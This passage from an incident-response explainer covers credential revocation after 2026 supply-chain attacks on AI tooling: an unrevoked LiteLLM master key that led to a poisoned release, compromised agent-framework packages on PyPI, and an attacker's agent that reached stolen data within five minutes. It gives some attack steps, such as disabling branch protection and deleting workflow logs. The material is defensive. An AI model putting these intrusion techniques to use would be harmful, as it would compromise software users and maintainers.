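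The company also has to look for access that the agent or an intruder created. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes an October attack through ConnectWise's cloud backup service. ConnectWise could disable its own connections to customers, but could not determine what had changed in every customer's Microsoft 365 account. In some accounts, Microsoft found new credentials and changed permissions, which could keep working after the original connection closed. The article calls for "testable revocation", which includes confirming that no access remains after a disconnection.

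### Why rotation can leave tokens alive

Rotating a secret stops a program from using the old one to request new tokens, but tokens already issued may keep working because many services check only a token's signature and expiry time. If a thief gets a one-hour token at 10:00 and the company replaces the secret at 10:05, the token can still work until 11:00.

When Microsoft's agent-framework package was compromised on November 17, 2026, the malicious code requested new Azure tokens using the machine's own identity, which involves no stored secret that a company could rotate. The second malicious version also tried to get identity tokens from GitHub's build system. StepSecurity, quoted by Help Net Security, warns that rotating stored secrets will not cancel identity tokens already issued. It advises reviewing which workflows may request such tokens, which outside identities the cloud account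 trusts, and which roles its machines have. It found no confirmation that the code had obtained any tokens.

The attacker also kept their own access to PyPI after the first response. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the two releases 33 minutes apart, and PyPI had already quarantined the first when the attacker uploaded the second. Removing a bad release doesn't revoke the uploader's right to publish another. None of the reports explain how the attacker gained publishing rights.

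### The LiteLLM key that nobody revoked

On May 27, 2026, an employee of LiteLLM, the model gateway, mistakenly published a configuration file on GitHub that contained the master key to a system that runs agents. The team quickly noticed, replaced the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that nobody revoked the master key.

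An attacker used the key on October 10, 136 days later. The system held a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and its scope had not been narrowed, so it gave the attacker access to every repository. The attacker then ran workflows on temporary branches to steal two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM had tightened its release process after an attack in March. Normally, an account tied to a device in its office had to approve each release. In the week of the October attack, LiteLLM had temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release so that it could ship fixes more often. On October 21, the attacker used one engineer's token to start the release of version 1.107.0 and another's to approve it. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the attacker used an owner's token to switch off branch protection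 and a third account to delete the workflow records. The device rule might have stopped the release, but someone with an owner's rights might have found a way around it.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. Some may have been automated copies, so this isn't a count of victims. The attacker began checking which AI models the stolen AWS keys gave access to after only about four and a half hours.

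A login attempt in May would have shown that the old master key still worked. The company in the example should therefore close a revocation task only after checking that the old credential no longer works. A token limited to opening pull requests in one repository would also have given the attacker far less access.

Other companies made mistakes like LiteLLM's in 2026. Vectra AI notes that on March 1 Aqua, which develops Trivy, revoked the credentials it knew about, but at least one identity stayed usable. The malicious Trivy release followed on March 19. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Microsoft apparently never rotated secrets stolen in May, and that the same attacker seems to have used them to compromise 73 more repositories.

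### Five minutes to respond

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an agent went from a GitHub search to copying data in five minutes. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this was one observed case, not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general and did not name ARTEX, but the speed matters whichever tool the attacker used.

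| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent goes from search to data | 5 minutes |
| Storm-3168's main run of deletions | About 7 minutes |
| Malicious agent-framework releases stay available | About 45 minutes |
| A GitHub installation token expires without revocation | Up to 1 hour |
| PyPI quarantines LiteLLM 1.107.0 after a researcher reports it | 77 minutes |

A person who has to read an alert, find the right page and log in will probably take longer than five minutes, so a decoy alarm should trigger the first three steps automatically. A false alarm in the preparation job wastes perhaps an hour of work. A false alarm in a release job may stop it after it has published to npm but before it publishes to PyPI, and a maintainer then has to decide whether to finish the release or withdraw what is already public.

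The company can measure its revocation time in a drill. A script uses the job's access to read the list of pull requests once a second while a tester triggers a decoy. The revocation time for that credential is the time from the alarm to the first refused request. The drill should test the broker, GitHub and the cloud account separately, because some may cut off access at once while others allow it until a token expires.

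Even a good result in the drill leaves a gap of seconds or minutes in which only limits at the receiving service can help. Storm-3168 tried more than 100 times to delete storage accounts during its seven-minute run. Most of the targeted accounts were lost, but resource locks and deletion protection blocked some attempts even though the stolen identity had broad rights.
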